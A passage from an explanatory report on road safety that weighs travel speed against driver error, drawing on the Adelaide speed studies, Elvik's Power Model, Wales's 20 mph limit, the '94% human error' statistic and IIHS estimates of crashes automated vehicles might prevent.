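or 40 km/h. An extra 10 km/h of travel speed has turned a near miss into a 40 km/h impact. The table repeats the calculation for other speeds and adds the risk of serious injury from the Waymo researchers' pedestrian formula.

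| Travel speed | Distance left for braking | Impact speed | Pedestrian's risk of serious injury |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 km/h | 13.8 m | 0 | none |
| 55 km/h | 12.4 m | 28 km/h | 10% |
| 60 km/h | 11.0 m | 40 km/h | 21% |
| 70 km/h | 8.2 m | 58 km/h | 50% |

The jump is so large because a car loses most of its speed near the end of braking. Each metre of braking reduces the square of the speed by the same amount, so the first metre from 60 km/h removes only 1.5 km/h, while the last removes 13.5 km/h. A driver who needs one more metre to stop therefore hits at 13.5 km/h.

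The difference in impact speed depends on how far ahead the pedestrian steps out. At 20 metres, the two cars hit at 37 and 55 km/h. At less than 13.9 metres, neither driver brakes before impact, so the impact speeds differ by the original 10 km/h. Beyond 36.5 metres, both cars stop in time. A car travelling at 30 km/h stops in 13.3 metres, which is less than a car at 50 km/h covers before its driver starts to brake.

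Drivers often do worse than this example. With a reaction time of 1.5 seconds and a wet road that allows braking at only 5 m/s², stopping from 50 km/h takes 40 metres. Many drivers never brake, as in nearly half of the crashes MUARC investigated, so they hit at their full travel speed. Other people also have less time to get out of the way of a fast car, and they often overestimate the time they have, according to the European Commission's *Speed and speeding* (2025).

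### Serious injury by travel speed

Event data recorders let researchers relate travel speed directly to injury, without assumptions about reaction and braking. Doecke, Dutschke and colleagues (2021), in *Travel speed and the risk of serious injury in vehicle crashes*, did this for 1,618 impacts involving cars and other light vehicles. They used the highest speed recorded in the seconds before the crash as the travel speed, and fitted a logistic curve for each type of impact. They defined a serious injury as MAIS3+ or death. The next table compares the travel speeds at which the risk reached 1% with the impact speeds from Doecke's 2020 study.

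| Type of impact | Travel speed at 1% risk | Impact speed at 1% risk (2020 study) |
|---|---|---|
| Head-on | 17 km/h | 28 km/h |
| Single vehicle | 48 km/h | no separate curve |
| Side | 58 km/h | 51 km/h |
| Front | 81 km/h | 64 km/h |
| Rear | 96 km/h | 67 km/h |

In side, front and rear impacts the travel speed is higher than the impact speed, as expected if cars slow down before contact. In head-on crashes it is lower, which braking can't explain. This is probably because the 2020 study defined head-on speed as half the closing speed, whereas the travel speed is that of one car. A car travelling at 17 km/h may meet an oncoming car doing 80 km/h. Both head-on figures also come from the uncertain lower tail of a logistic curve, so 17 km/h is a poor basis for a speed limit. It does suggest that, where cars can meet head-on, slowing one of them does little for its occupants unless the other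 slows too.

Across all impact types, the risk reached 1% at 63 km/h, a figure that depends on the mix of crashes in the sample. All these risks apply once a crash has happened, so they exclude the effect of speed on how often cars crash.

### The Adelaide studies

Crash records alone are not enough to work out how much more often fast drivers crash, because they omit people who drove just as fast without crashing. In *Travelling Speed and the Risk of Crash Involvement*, Kloeden, McLean and colleagues (1997) used a case-control study in Adelaide, South Australia, to address this. The cases were 151 cars in casualty crashes in 60 km/h zones. Investigators went to each scene and reconstructed the car's free travelling speed, meaning its speed before the driver reacted and when neither traffic nor a turn was slowing it. For each case, they used a laser gun to measure the speeds of four other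 cars travelling in the same direction at the same place, time of day and day of the week.

The comparison uses odds, the number of crashed cars divided by the number of control cars at each speed. At 60 km/h there were 29 crashed cars and 205 control cars, a ratio of 0.14. At 65 km/h there were 36 and 127, a ratio of 0.28, so the risk was twice as high. *Updated estimates of the relationship between speed and road safety* (Elvik, Vadeby and colleagues, 2019) reprints these counts.

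| Travel speed | Crashed cars | Control cars | Relative risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 29 | 205 | 1.0 |
| 65 km/h | 36 | 127 | 2.0 |
| 70 km/h | 20 | 34 | 4.2 |
| 75 km/h | 9 | 6 | 10.6 |
| 80 km/h | 9 | 2 | 31.8 |

SafetyNet's *Speed and accident risk* (2007), from a European road safety project, compares these risks with those of drink-driving. Driving at 65 km/h in a 60 km/h zone raised the risk about as much as a blood alcohol concentration of 0.05 g/dl (1.8 times), and driving at 80 km/h about as much as 0.21 g/dl (30.5 times). The figure for 80 km/h is fragile because it depends on only two control cars. With a third, it would have been 21 times.

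In *Reanalysis of Travelling Speed and the Risk of Crash Involvement*, Kloeden, McLean and Glonek (2002) smoothed out this noise by fitting a single curve to the same data. They also allowed for errors in the reconstructed speeds. They found that the risk roughly doubled with every 5 km/h increase between 60 and 80 km/h. Four doublings make the risk at 80 km/h about 16 times the risk at 60, half the raw figure.

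Elvik and colleagues accept two criticisms of the method made by Ezra Hauer, a road safety researcher. The first is that cars were matched by place and time but not by driver, which is a real weakness because some of the extra risk may be due to the kind of people who speed. Hauer also argued that odds ratios can inflate the risk, so Elvik and colleagues re-analysed the data using crashed cars as a share of all cars in the sample. That share was 12% at 60 km/h and cannot exceed 100%, so this measure could not show any speed to be more than about eight times as dangerous as 60 km/h. The odds ratio is the better measure here because crashes are so rare among all trips that odds and risks are nearly the same.

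Crash risk rose less steeply with speed on country roads than in the city. *Travelling speed and the risk of crash involvement on rural roads* (Kloeden, Ponte and McLean, 2001) compared 83 crashed cars with 830 controls where the limit was 80 km/h or more. Risk climbed steeply above the mean speed of traffic, and drivers below the mean had a lower risk than average. *Travelling speed and the risk of crash involvement*, a conference paper by the same researchers that year, estimated that risk doubled with an increase of 5 km/h in the city and 10 km/h in the country.

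### Do slow drivers crash more?

The finding about slow drivers contradicts one of the best-known results in road safety. In 1964 David Solomon compared the speeds of 10,000 drivers in crashes on about 970 km of US rural highways with the speeds of ordinary traffic there. Crash rates followed a U-shaped curve, lowest near the mean speed and higher for both slower and faster drivers. In 1968 Julie Cirillo found the same shape on interstate highways, using data on 2,000 vehicles in crashes between cars travelling in the same direction. People have cited the curve ever since as evidence that slow drivers are as dangerous as fast ones.

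The Federal Highway Administration's *Synthesis of Safety Research Related to Speed and Speed Management* (1998) reviews the problems with these studies. Many of the slow cars were probably turning, stopping or just entering the road, but Solomon's team had measured traffic speeds away from junctions and driveways. A car waiting to turn left therefore counted as slow in the crash data, while such cars were missing from the traffic data. A research team in Indiana examined 114 crashes with better speed measurements and found that 44% involved turning vehicles. With those crashes excluded, the curve was almost flat for drivers within 25 km/h of the mean speed. The few drivers much faster or slower than that still had six times the average risk.

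Solomon's crash speeds also came from police reports, drivers and witnesses, and errors in those estimates can create a U-shaped curve even when risk is the same at every speed. For example, if 10% of drivers on a road travel at 70 km/h, 80% at 90 and 10% at 110, all with the same risk, then 100 drivers who crash would be split 10, 80 and 10. If the police misjudge the speeds of 20 of the 80 by 20 km/h, half upwards and half downwards, the recorded counts become 20, 60 and 20. Slow drivers then make up 10% of the traffic but 20% of the recorded crashes, so they appear to have twice the average risk, and so do fast drivers.

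Alcohol, rather than low speed itself, may explain some of the remaining crashes among slow drivers. The Federal Highway Administration's review cites a study of night-time police stops in which 48% of drivers travelling more than 16 km/h below the limit were drunk, compared with 9% of those travelling at least 16 km/h above it.

In 1971, Hauer proposed an explanation for the U shape. A driver at the median speed encounters the fewest other cars going the same way, since faster drivers overtake more cars and slower drivers are overtaken by more. The geometry is correct, but in 1996 fewer than a third of US crashes, and only 5% of fatal ones, involved vehicles travelling in the same direction, so these encounters can't account for much serious injury.

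*A Case Control Study of Speed and Crash Risk* (Davis, Davuluri and Pei, 2006) tested for the U shape in run-off-road crashes in Adelaide and Minnesota. The analysis accounted for uncertainty in each reconstructed speed. Risk rose with speed in both places, with no sign of a U, but the study had only about ten crashes from each, too few to detect a modest rise in risk among slow drivers.

The U shape is probably mostly an artefact, because it is strongest where the speed data are least reliable and weaker where investigators measured or reconstructed the speeds. Someone driving very slowly on a fast road may still be at extra risk. But an automated vehicle that keeps to the limit while surrounding traffic exceeds it by 10 km/h would be well within the flat part of the Indiana curve. Even Solomon found that crashes were much more severe at high speed, so the dispute is only about how often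 slow drivers crash.

### Absolute speed, speeding and speed differences

Arguments about speed often confuse several quantities. *Absolute speed* determines stopping distance and energy. *Speed above the limit* is what the European Commission calls excessive speed, as distinct from inappropriate speed, which is too fast for the traffic, road or weather but may be legal. *Speed differences* are measured between vehicles on the same road.

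A car needs the same distance to stop from 60 km/h whether the limit is 50 or 70. Drivers just over the limit still account for much of the harm from speeding. In the Adelaide re-analysis, Kloeden and colleagues estimated that nearly 60% of the benefit of ending speeding in 60 km/h zones would come from drivers travelling at 61 to 75 km/h. Each of these drivers had a lower risk than a driver at 80 km/h, but there were so many of them that together they accounted for more crashes.

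The effect of a car's absolute speed is hard to separate from the effect of its speed relative to surrounding traffic. Kloeden and colleagues fitted one curve to each, and both worked about equally well. In a 60 km/h zone where traffic averages about 60, a car travelling at 75 is both fast and 15 km/h faster than the rest, so it is hard to tell from the data which matters. The researchers attributed the risk to absolute speed mainly on physical grounds.

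Comparisons between whole roads also do not show whether differences in speed cause crashes. The European Commission cites a study of motorways in and around London in which a 1% increase in the variation of speeds was associated with 0.3% more crashes at the same mean speed. But roads with more varied speeds can have more crashes even if the differences themselves are harmless. Suppose a driver's risk is 1 at 60 km/h and doubles with every 5 km/h increase in speed. If everyone drives at 60, the average risk is 1. If half the drivers travel at 50, with a risk of 0.25, and half at 70, with a risk of 4, the mean speed is still 60 but the average risk is 2.1, because the fast drivers raise the average more than the slow drivers lower it. Making the slow drivers speed up would reduce the variation in speeds but increase the average risk.

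### The Power Model

Road authorities mostly need to know what happens when a whole stream of traffic slows down. The Swedish researcher Göran Nilsson's *Power Model* predicts this from the mean speed before and after the change:

**crashes after = crashes before × (mean speed after ÷ mean speed before)ⁿ**

Nilsson argued from physics for an exponent n of 2 for all injury crashes, 3 for crashes with a death or serious injury, and 4 for fatal crashes. The number of victims falls slightly faster than the number of crashes, because each crash also hurts fewer people at lower speeds. For people killed or seriously injured, Nilsson applied the third power to one victim per crash and the sixth power to the rest. If 100 crashes with a death or serious injury had 120 such victims and the mean speed fell by 5%, the model would predict 100 × 0.95³ + 20 × 0.95⁶, or about 100 victims, a reduction of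 16%.

Rune Elvik, of Norway's Institute of Transport Economics, has re-estimated the exponents several times. In *The Power Model of the relationship between speed and road safety* (2009), he pooled 526 estimates from 115 studies. The exponent for people seriously injured was 3.0 (95% interval 2.0 to 4.0), or 2.0 in towns (0.8 to 3.2). For crashes that damaged only property it was 1.0. With exponents of 3.0 and 1.0, a 5% reduction in mean speed cuts serious injuries by 14% and damage-only crashes by 5%, so counting all crashes would miss most of the benefit.

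A decade later, Elvik and colleagues used only studies with data from after 2000 that examined changes in speed limits or enforcement. They excluded measures such as speed humps, which change the road as well as the speed. Their exponents rose to 5.5 for deaths and 3.9 for injury crashes. They did not estimate an exponent for serious injuries.

Elvik had by then also questioned the formula itself. In the Power Model only the percentage change matters, so going from 100 to 75 km/h prevents the same share of deaths as going from 20 to 15. Elvik (2013), in *A re-parameterisation of the Power Model*, found this implausible, because hardly any crashes at 20 km/h are fatal. The alternative is an exponential model, in which the change in km/h matters:

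crashes after = crashes before × e^(β × (mean speed after − mean speed before))

The current values of β are 0.08 for deaths and 0.06 for injury crashes. The table applies each version to a road where the mean speed falls from 80 to 76 km/h. Nilsson's column uses the exponents for crashes.

| Outcome | Nilsson | Elvik, 2009 | Elvik and colleagues, power | Elvik and colleagues, exponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
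| Deaths | −19% | −20% | −25% | −27% |
| Serious injuries | −14% | −14% | no estimate | no estimate |
| Injury crashes | −10% | −7% | −18% | −21% |

In the older sets of exponents, the one for serious injuries is always between those for injury crashes and deaths. If that still holds, the new exponents imply that serious injuries on this road would decrease by roughly 18 to 27%. Combining the old serious-injury exponent of 3.0 with the new ones would give the odd result that serious injuries decrease less than injury crashes as a whole.

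The two formulas give different predictions at lower speeds. If the mean speed falls from 40 to 38 km/h, also a 5% drop, the power formula again predicts 25% fewer deaths, but the exponential formula predicts 15% fewer. Both fit the data almost perfectly, partly because Elvik averaged the estimates in bands of 10 km/h before fitting. Only one of the 18 estimates for deaths in the 2019 analysis starts from a mean speed below 60 km/h, so both formulas are extrapolations when applied to city streets, though the exponential one is more plausible there.

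The new exponents may also be too high. A simple weighted average of the same data gave 4.4 for deaths and 2.4 for injury crashes. Elvik and colleagues suggest that the effect of speed has grown because stability control and brake assistance now let a driver avoid a crash at 50 km/h but not at 55. That is possible, but only a handful of their studies cover roads with speeds near 55 km/h. In the most extreme of these, from Canada, mean speed fell by 3.3 km/h and injury crashes halved. The change in speed alone can hardly explain so large a drop.

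Even with a high β of 0.06, an extra 5 km/h means 35% more injury crashes, compared with a doubling in Adelaide. When a limit changes, mostly the same people drive at a different speed, so the type of driver matters less. The gap between the two results therefore suggests that Hauer was right about drivers, although the Adelaide crashes were also more severe than the average injury crash. MUARC later estimated that driving 5 km/h over the limit carries 1.44 times the risk, which is much closer to the 35% increase.

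### What happened when limits changed

When a speed limit is lowered, the mean speed falls by much less than the limit does. When Norway cut the limit from 80 to 70 km/h on 741 km of road, the mean speed fell from 75.3 to 71.2 km/h, according to the studies that Elvik and colleagues collected. Deaths fell by 29% and injury crashes by 18%. South Australia changed its default urban limit from 60 to 50 km/h. On roads where the mean speed fell from 55.8 to 52.0 km/h, injury crashes fell by 23% and deaths by 37%, although the estimate for deaths is imprecise. Kloeden and colleagues had used the Adelaide risk curve to predict 21 to 28% fewer casualty crashes on such roads.

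Many cities have since lowered their speed limits to 30 km/h. The European Commission reports that city-wide limits at this level reduced road deaths by 37% on average and hardly affected travel times. However, any one city has few road deaths, and the number varies a lot from year to year.

On 17 September 2023, Wales lowered the default limit on restricted roads nationwide, mostly residential and busy pedestrian streets, from 30 to 20 mph (48 to 32 km/h). The length of road with a 20 mph limit rose from about 870 to 13,000 km, according to *Welsh road casualties fall 35% on 20mph and 30mph roads* (Browning, 2026). Analysts count casualties on 20 and 30 mph roads together, because otherwise casualties would appear to move from one group to the other. *Default 20mph speed limit on restricted roads* (Transport for Wales, 2025) reports that mean speed fell by 3.8 mph (6 km/h).

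*What impact has 20mph had on road safety in Wales?* (2026), by the Welsh parliament's research service, Senedd Research, compares the year to June 2023 with 2024. On 20 and 30 mph roads in Wales, collisions with injuries fell by 22.5% and all casualties by 23.8%. The number of people killed or seriously injured fell by 11.0%, while it rose by 0.3% on such roads in England and by 8.0% in Scotland.

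The 11% fall is probably too low. In spring 2023, Dyfed-Powys, one of the four Welsh police forces, switched to the injury-list software that raises counts of serious injuries. Adjusting for this change makes the fall 17.4%. On faster Welsh roads, where the default limit did not apply, the same adjustment reduced an apparent increase from 21.2% to 7.4%.

If the 6 km/h drop applied to all the affected roads, the exponential model would predict 31% fewer injury crashes with the current coefficient and 19% fewer with the one Elvik published in 2013. The observed fall of 22.5% is closer to 19%, and closer still after subtracting the 4.7% fall in England. The model fits the severity pattern less well, because serious casualties should have fallen by more than total casualties but fell by less, even after adjustment. Serious injuries are much rarer than slight ones, so their count is noisier, and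 the adjustment is an estimate. The Welsh results are therefore good evidence that lower speeds prevent injuries, but weaker evidence of how many serious injuries they prevent.

Newer figures show larger falls. Browning reports 378 casualties on these roads from April to June 2026, down 35% from 584 in the same months of 2023, and 37% fewer collisions. But the Welsh Government's *Road collisions and casualties continue to fall* also gives a 22% fall in collisions since spring 2025, when the new limit had already been in force for a year and a half. Nearly half of the three-year drop in collisions therefore came in the last year, and the change in the limit is unlikely to explain all of it. Peters (2026) notes in *Wales has just had its fewest spring road crashes on record* that statisticians have also queried South Wales Police's injury records.

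*Reform wants Wales's 20mph limit scrapped* (Peters, 2026) reports that Reform, a party that opposes the limit, cited a different total of 1,361 people killed or seriously injured in Wales in 2025. That total covers all roads, including faster ones the policy did not apply to, and the change in police software has increased it.

Traffic volume is the largest gap in the evidence. If drivers moved to other roads or made fewer trips, casualties on 20 mph streets would fall even if each kilometre driven were as dangerous as before. The Welsh Government (2026) said in May that it had not yet decided whether its traffic counts were good enough to use. The independent evaluator was to assess them from October 2026, and the final report is due in 2029.

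## What driver error explains

Driving too fast is a decision, so crash investigators usually count it as a driver error, along with looking the wrong way or falling asleep at the wheel. The familiar claim that human error causes more than 90% of crashes therefore includes many crashes in which speed played a part. Smith's *Human error as a cause of vehicle crashes* traces the claim through several decades of research. An American study from 1979 put the share at 90 to 93%, a British one from 1980 at 95%, and another American one from 2001 at 99%. The studies did not all mean the same thing by "error" or "cause", and the 1979 study explains its meaning most fully.

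### The Indiana study

Treat, Tumbas and colleagues (1979), in *Tri-Level Study of the Causes of Traffic Accidents*, investigated crashes in Monroe County, Indiana, at three levels of detail. They collected police reports and licence records for the whole county. Technicians went to the scene of 2,258 crashes, interviewed the drivers and measured the skid marks. A team that included a psychologist, an automotive engineer and a reconstruction specialist then examined 420 of these crashes in depth. About three-quarters of the crashes damaged only property.

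The investigators used a "but for" test, counting a factor as a cause only if the crash would not have happened without it. They called a cause certain if they had no doubt about it, which they likened to 95% confidence, and probable if they were about 80% confident. The table gives the in-depth team's results.

| Kind of factor | Certain cause | Certain or probable cause |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 70.7% | 92.6% |
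| Road and weather | 12.4% | 33.8% |
| Vehicle | 4.5% | 12.6% |

The last column adds up to 139% because a crash could have several causes. The famous figure of over 90% depends on including probable causes as well as certain ones. When team members later put numbers on their judgements in 36 crashes, their median confidence was 90% for "certain" and 73% for "probable", which was lower than the labels implied.

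The split between human and vehicle causes also depends on what the investigators regarded as normal. They compared each driver with an alert, sober person who drives defensively, and each car with the manufacturing standards of the time. Treat and colleagues pointed out that they would have listed many more vehicle causes if a normal car had come with radar-operated brakes. Many new cars now have such brakes, so by the same rule, a crash in which a distracted driver hits the car ahead could count as a failure of both the driver and the car.

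Hindsight was another problem. Treat and colleagues cited experiments in which people who knew how a case had ended overestimated how predictable the outcome had been. An investigator who knows that a crash happened may likewise overestimate the driver's chance of avoiding it. Treat and colleagues therefore warned that removing a factor would not necessarily prevent the percentage of crashes attributed to it. A human cause also did not require a remedy aimed at the driver, since better brake lights or automatic braking can make up for inattention.

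### How the US survey arrived at 94%

Nearly 30 years later, Congress asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety agency, for a nationally representative survey. NHTSA's *National Motor Vehicle Crash Causation Survey* (2008) describes how researchers monitored emergency radio and tried to reach each crash before the police cleared it. They included a crash only if it happened between 6 a.m. and midnight, an ambulance was sent, and at least one car, van, SUV or light truck needed towing. Between July 2005 and December 2007 they investigated about 5,470 such crashes, weighted to represent 2.19 million.

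For each crash, the researchers recorded what the vehicle was doing beforehand, the *critical event* that made the crash imminent, such as leaving the road or crossing a junction, and the *critical reason* for that event, normally one per crash. They also listed other factors that were present, such as fatigue or a wet road, without judging whether these had contributed.

NHTSA's *Critical Reasons for Crashes Investigated* (2015) assigns the critical reason to a driver in 94% of crashes (±2.2 percentage points), to a vehicle in 2% and to the road or weather in 2%. The critical reason was unknown in the remaining 2%.

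NHTSA warned in both publications against treating the critical reason as the cause. The critical reason is often the last failure in the chain of events before a crash, and because a human driver is steering and braking until the end, that failure is usually the driver's. A badly designed junction or a worn tyre comes earlier and is seldom coded as the critical reason. The researchers also inspected vehicles only from the outside, so they could easily miss a mechanical fault.

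Two crashes from the survey show how much could depend on one judgement. In the first, a pickup driver accelerated to pass a minivan on a wet, curving highway and lost control. The rear tyres had less than 1 mm of tread, but the researchers gave the critical reason as driving too fast for the conditions. *Challenging common assumptions around autonomous vehicles to maximize safety* (Mueller, 2022) describes a Toyota Camry that skidded on standing water in a bend and hit a pole, seriously injuring its driver. Its rear tyres had no tread left. The researchers gave the tyres as the critical reason and listed excessive speed for the conditions only as an associated factor. The first crash was therefore counted in the 94% and the second in the 2%, though both involved rain, bald tyres and driving too fast for the conditions. The margin of ±2.2 points covers sampling error but not the researchers'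 choice of critical reason.

### How the figure became an argument for automation

Several NHTSA officials had told Smith that they deliberately avoided speaking of causes when they used the survey, but the agency dropped this caution when it promoted automated vehicles. VICE quotes an agency web page that cited the "fact" that "94% of serious crashes are due to human error" as the basis for the vehicles' potential to save lives. According to Streetsblog's *The 94% Error* (2020), NHTSA's Jack Danielson made much the same claim to a congressional committee in 2017.

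The web page was wrong about severity as well as cause. In the survey, 48% of drivers had no injury, and the police rated only about 11% as killed or as having an "A" injury, the grade for suspected serious injuries. The 94% figure therefore covers crashes bad enough for a tow truck and an ambulance, most of which caused no serious injuries.

The best-known critic of the 94 percent figure was Jennifer Homendy, who chaired the National Transportation Safety Board, an independent agency that investigates transport disasters. In an interview in Streetsblog's *‘It Ain’t 94 Percent’* (2022), Homendy accepted that road users have a responsibility to make safe decisions. But she objected that the figure let planners, engineers and regulators "off the hook", and that developers of automated vehicles used it to argue that their cars would fix the problem. NHTSA removed the figure from its materials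 within days of her raising it with the Associated Press in January 2022. Soon afterwards, the US transport department adopted the Safe System approach, which involves designing roads, vehicles and speeds on the assumption that people will make mistakes.

Driver error is a necessary part of most crashes. The Indiana team asked whether each crash would have happened without the error, and was certain in 71% of cases that it would not have. VICE went too far in calling the statistic "made up". Its claim that no good evidence shows human error to be the cause of most crashes is fair if "the cause" means the only cause. Removing the driver would not necessarily prevent these crashes, because whatever replaces the driver can make errors too.

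### What drivers got wrong

The next table shows, by type, the crashes that the US survey assigned to drivers. The shares come from the 2015 publication and the examples from the 2008 report, which has slightly different totals.

| Type of error | Share | Most common examples |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition | 41% | Not looking properly (20%), distraction inside the car (11%) |
| Decision | 33% | Too fast for conditions (8%), too fast for a bend (5%), wrong assumption about another road user (5%) |
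| Performance | 11% | Overcorrecting (5%), poor steering (5%) |
| Incapacitation | 7% | Falling asleep (3%), heart attack or other physical impairment (2%) |
| Other or unknown | 8% | |

The survey's term for incapacitation is "non-performance". Its list of critical reasons has no separate entry for alcohol, so a crash in which a drunk driver ran a red light could appear under recognition or decision errors.

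The Indiana team, which could name several errors per crash, found recognition errors in 56% of crashes and decision errors in 52%. The most common single errors were failing to look properly (23%), excessive speed (17%) and inattention (15%). Decision errors probably make up a smaller share of the US survey partly because it records only one reason per crash. If a driver approaches a junction too fast and then fails to see a car, the failure to see it comes last and is more likely to be recorded as the reason.

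European researchers have used a different scheme, which separates what went wrong just before the crash from the reasons behind it. *Main factors causing fatal crashes* (Papadimitriou, 2024) summarises an in-depth study of 997 crashes in six countries. About half of the car drivers made a timing error, acting too late, too early or not at all, and 15% made a speed error. These errors resulted from distraction, fatigue, alcohol or a misunderstanding of the situation, and sometimes from the design of the road.

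All these studies rely on people reconstructing events afterwards, often from drivers' memories. *Naturalistic driving* studies avoid this by using cameras and sensors in volunteers' cars to record their driving for months. *Driver crash risk factors and prevalence evaluation using naturalistic driving data* (Dingus et al., 2016) analysed 905 such recorded crashes in the United States and found error, impairment, fatigue or distraction in almost 90% of them. It is reassuring that such a different method agrees with the older figures, but this study also counts crashes in which a factor was present.

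The recordings also show how often drivers do the same things without crashing. Dingus and colleagues found that drivers were distracted for about half of ordinary driving time, and that distraction roughly doubled the odds of a crash. If both figures hold, two-thirds of crashes happen to distracted drivers, but half of those would have happened anyway, so ending all distraction would prevent about a third of all crashes. The risk varies widely by task. Papadimitriou gives a risk of about 1.5 times the normal level for hands-free phone calls, 3 to 3.5 times for hand-held ones and more than 6 times for texting.

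### Mistakes, violations and speed

Papadimitriou follows the psychologist James Reason in separating unintended mistakes, such as misjudging a gap, from deliberate violations, such as jumping a red light to save time. Reason also described *latent errors*, which arise because a system makes people likely to go wrong. For example, in one crash in the US survey, leaves had completely covered a stop sign, and a driver new to the route went straight through the junction. The researchers attributed that crash to the road, but they could easily have recorded it as the driver's failure to look.

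The distinction matters for automation because software that never gets tired may still follow a rule that accepts too much risk. In the 2008 report, excessive speed, illegal manoeuvres, following too closely and aggressive driving together account for about 20% of the crashes assigned to drivers. Not all of these were deliberate. A driver can enter a bend too fast because nothing warned them how tight it was. Some recognition errors also begin with a choice, such as picking up a phone.

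The 94% already includes drivers who went too fast, so speed and error are not rival explanations. But these surveys count speed only where an investigator thought it excessive. If a driver travelling at a legal 50 km/h looks down at the radio and hits a pedestrian without braking, the critical reason is distraction, and speed is not recorded as a cause. Yet by the Waymo researchers' formula, the pedestrian's risk of serious injury would have been about a third as high at 30 km/h.

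Treat and colleagues used a separate label, "severity-increasing", for anything that made an impact faster without causing it. In their example, a driver brakes late with only the rear brakes working. If four good brakes would have stopped the car in time, the brake fault is a cause of the crash. If the car would still have hit something, but more slowly, the fault is severity-increasing. The label applied only to substandard performance, so it would not have covered an ordinary legal speed.

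### How many crashes could automation prevent?

Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) went back to the US survey to ask which errors an automated vehicle would avoid. Mueller, Cicchino and Zuby (2020), in *What humanlike errors do autonomous vehicles need to avoid to maximize safety?*, used all the driver-related factors in each file rather than the critical reason alone. They sorted them into five categories:

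- sensing and perceiving, such as distraction or failing to recognise a hazard
- predicting, such as misjudging a gap or another driver's intentions
- planning and deciding, such as speeding, illegal manoeuvres or following too closely
- execution and performance, such as overcorrecting or choosing the wrong evasive action
- incapacitation by alcohol, drugs, illness or sleep

If every vehicle on the road were automated, with sensors that always worked and systems that never failed, 33% of crashes would be prevented: those that involved incapacitation (10%) and those in which the only errors were in sensing and perceiving (23%). The other two-thirds might remain if the vehicles otherwise drove like people. This remaining group includes the crashes that involved planning and deciding errors (41% of all crashes), execution errors (23%) and prediction errors (17%).

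IIHS's *Self-driving vehicles could struggle to eliminate most crashes* (2020) gives the example of Elaine Herzberg, who was killed in March 2018 when an Uber test vehicle struck her as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona. The automated system had trouble identifying her, failed to predict that she would cross, and failed to take the right evasive action. Better sensors would have addressed only the first failure.

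PAVE (2020), a coalition of automated vehicle companies and other groups, immediately objected that developers can program a vehicle never to speed or break traffic laws. The study had found speeding in 23% of crashes and illegal manoeuvres in 15%. PAVE added these 38 percentage points to the original third, which early reports gave as 34%, and concluded that automated vehicles would prevent 72% of crashes.

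PAVE's objection to the headlines was reasonable. The one-third figure applies to vehicles that take the same risks as human drivers, and developers don't have to build such vehicles. But IIHS had already said this, and its researchers mainly advised putting safety ahead of passengers' wish to arrive sooner.

The 72% figure is also problematic because "speeding" in the survey includes driving too fast for the conditions, which can happen below the limit. The driver of the Camry with bald tyres was travelling near the posted 64 km/h, so a car programmed only to obey the speed limit might have entered the bend at the same speed. To avoid that crash, it would have had to recognise the standing water and slow down.

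Many of the crashes involved more than one error, since the shares for planning, execution and prediction add up to 81% although only 67% of crashes remained. A vehicle that never speeds can still misjudge a gap or swerve the wrong way. But preventing one necessary error is enough to prevent a crash, so IIHS was probably too strict in keeping every crash that combined a perception error with another kind. The survey's researchers did not judge which of the listed factors were necessary, so its data cannot show whether the right number is nearer 33% or 72%.

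On-road results suggest that the one-third figure was too low for at least one cautious operator. GHSA, which represents US state highway safety offices, cites a 2026 IIHS study in which Waymo's driverless vehicles had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers in the same cities. This number is similar to PAVE's sum but doesn't confirm it, because Waymo's cars share the road with human drivers, who sometimes hit them, and police-reportable crashes include many that are too minor for the US survey.

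The industry's replies also treated the study's estimate for crashes as an estimate for deaths. PAVE described the study as a forecast that automated vehicles would prevent only 34% of road deaths. Claims Journal's *Autonomous Vehicle Firms Dispute Insurance Study’s Low Estimate of Crash Prevention* (2020) reports that the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, a car industry group, replied that cutting deaths by a third would be something to be proud of. Mueller and colleagues had counted crashes, so their result would apply to deaths or serious injuries only if the same errors caused both severe and minor crashes.

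### The errors behind more serious crashes

Treat and colleagues compared Indiana crashes that injured or killed someone with those that only damaged property. Of the crashes that technicians attended, 26% involved an injury or death, but the share varied widely with the cause. The last column of the table, calculated from the study's counts, shows how common each cause was in injury crashes relative to damage-only crashes.

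| Cause | Crashes with an injury or death | Relative frequency in injury crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Alcohol impairment | 53% | 3.2 |
| Excessive speed | 42% | 2.1 |
| Performance errors | 40% | 1.9 |
| Inattention | 21% | 0.7 |
| Failing to look properly | 17% | 0.6 |
| Wrong assumption about another road user | 15% | 0.5 |

Failing to look properly was the most common error in the study, but it mostly led to collisions at junctions, and five in six of those collisions injured nobody. Excessive speed caused fewer crashes but was twice as common in crashes with injuries as in crashes without. The in-depth team found nearly the same result for speed, with injuries or deaths in 45% of the crashes it attributed to speed.

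The crashes date from the 1970s, and "injury" means any injury, not MAIS3+. Investigators may also have been more inclined to blame speed when they saw a badly damaged car. But the pattern fits the physics, because speeding makes an impact harder and drivers pulling out of a side road are often moving slowly.

European figures for fatal crashes support the same conclusion, though less reliably. Papadimitriou puts speeding at about 30% of fatal crashes and alcohol at about 25%. In the US survey, Mueller and colleagues found speeding in 23% of crashes, and alcohol, drugs, illness and sleep together in only 10%. Police forces in Europe record these factors in different ways, and the US survey left out the hours after midnight, when drunk driving is common, so crash severity explains only part of the difference.

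The third of crashes in the IIHS estimate could therefore account for more than a third of serious injuries, or less. Incapacitated drivers tend to have severe crashes, so replacing them with automated vehicles would prevent a larger share of serious injuries than of crashes. Crashes caused by perception errors alone make up most of that third and are probably milder than average. Most crashes that involve speeding are in the other two-thirds, where the outcome depends on the speeds that developers choose.

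## Speed and error weighed in the same crashes

To weigh speed against error, researchers need the travel and impact speeds of the cars that crashed, whether lawful or not, and the speeds of drivers who passed the same place safely. The US survey's record of excessive speed does not provide all of this, but MUARC collected it in its Enhanced Crash Investigation Study in Victoria, Australia.

### How the Monash study worked

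For *Application of a Modified Integrated Safety Chain Using In-Depth Crash Data*, Fitzharris, Lenné and colleagues recruited 400 injured drivers of passenger vehicles at Melbourne's two adult trauma hospitals from mid-2014 to the end of 2016. They report a consent rate of 67%. The drivers' 393 crashes involved 923 people, of whom 547 went to hospital and 18 died. Investigators interviewed the drivers or their families, read medical and police records, and inspected the cars and crash scenes. They then reconstructed the crashes with simulation software to estimate travel and impact speeds.

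The team considered more than 180 possible contributing factors, according to Monash University's *ECIS report released*. It rated its confidence in each factor it accepted as high, medium or low (Fitzharris, 2016).

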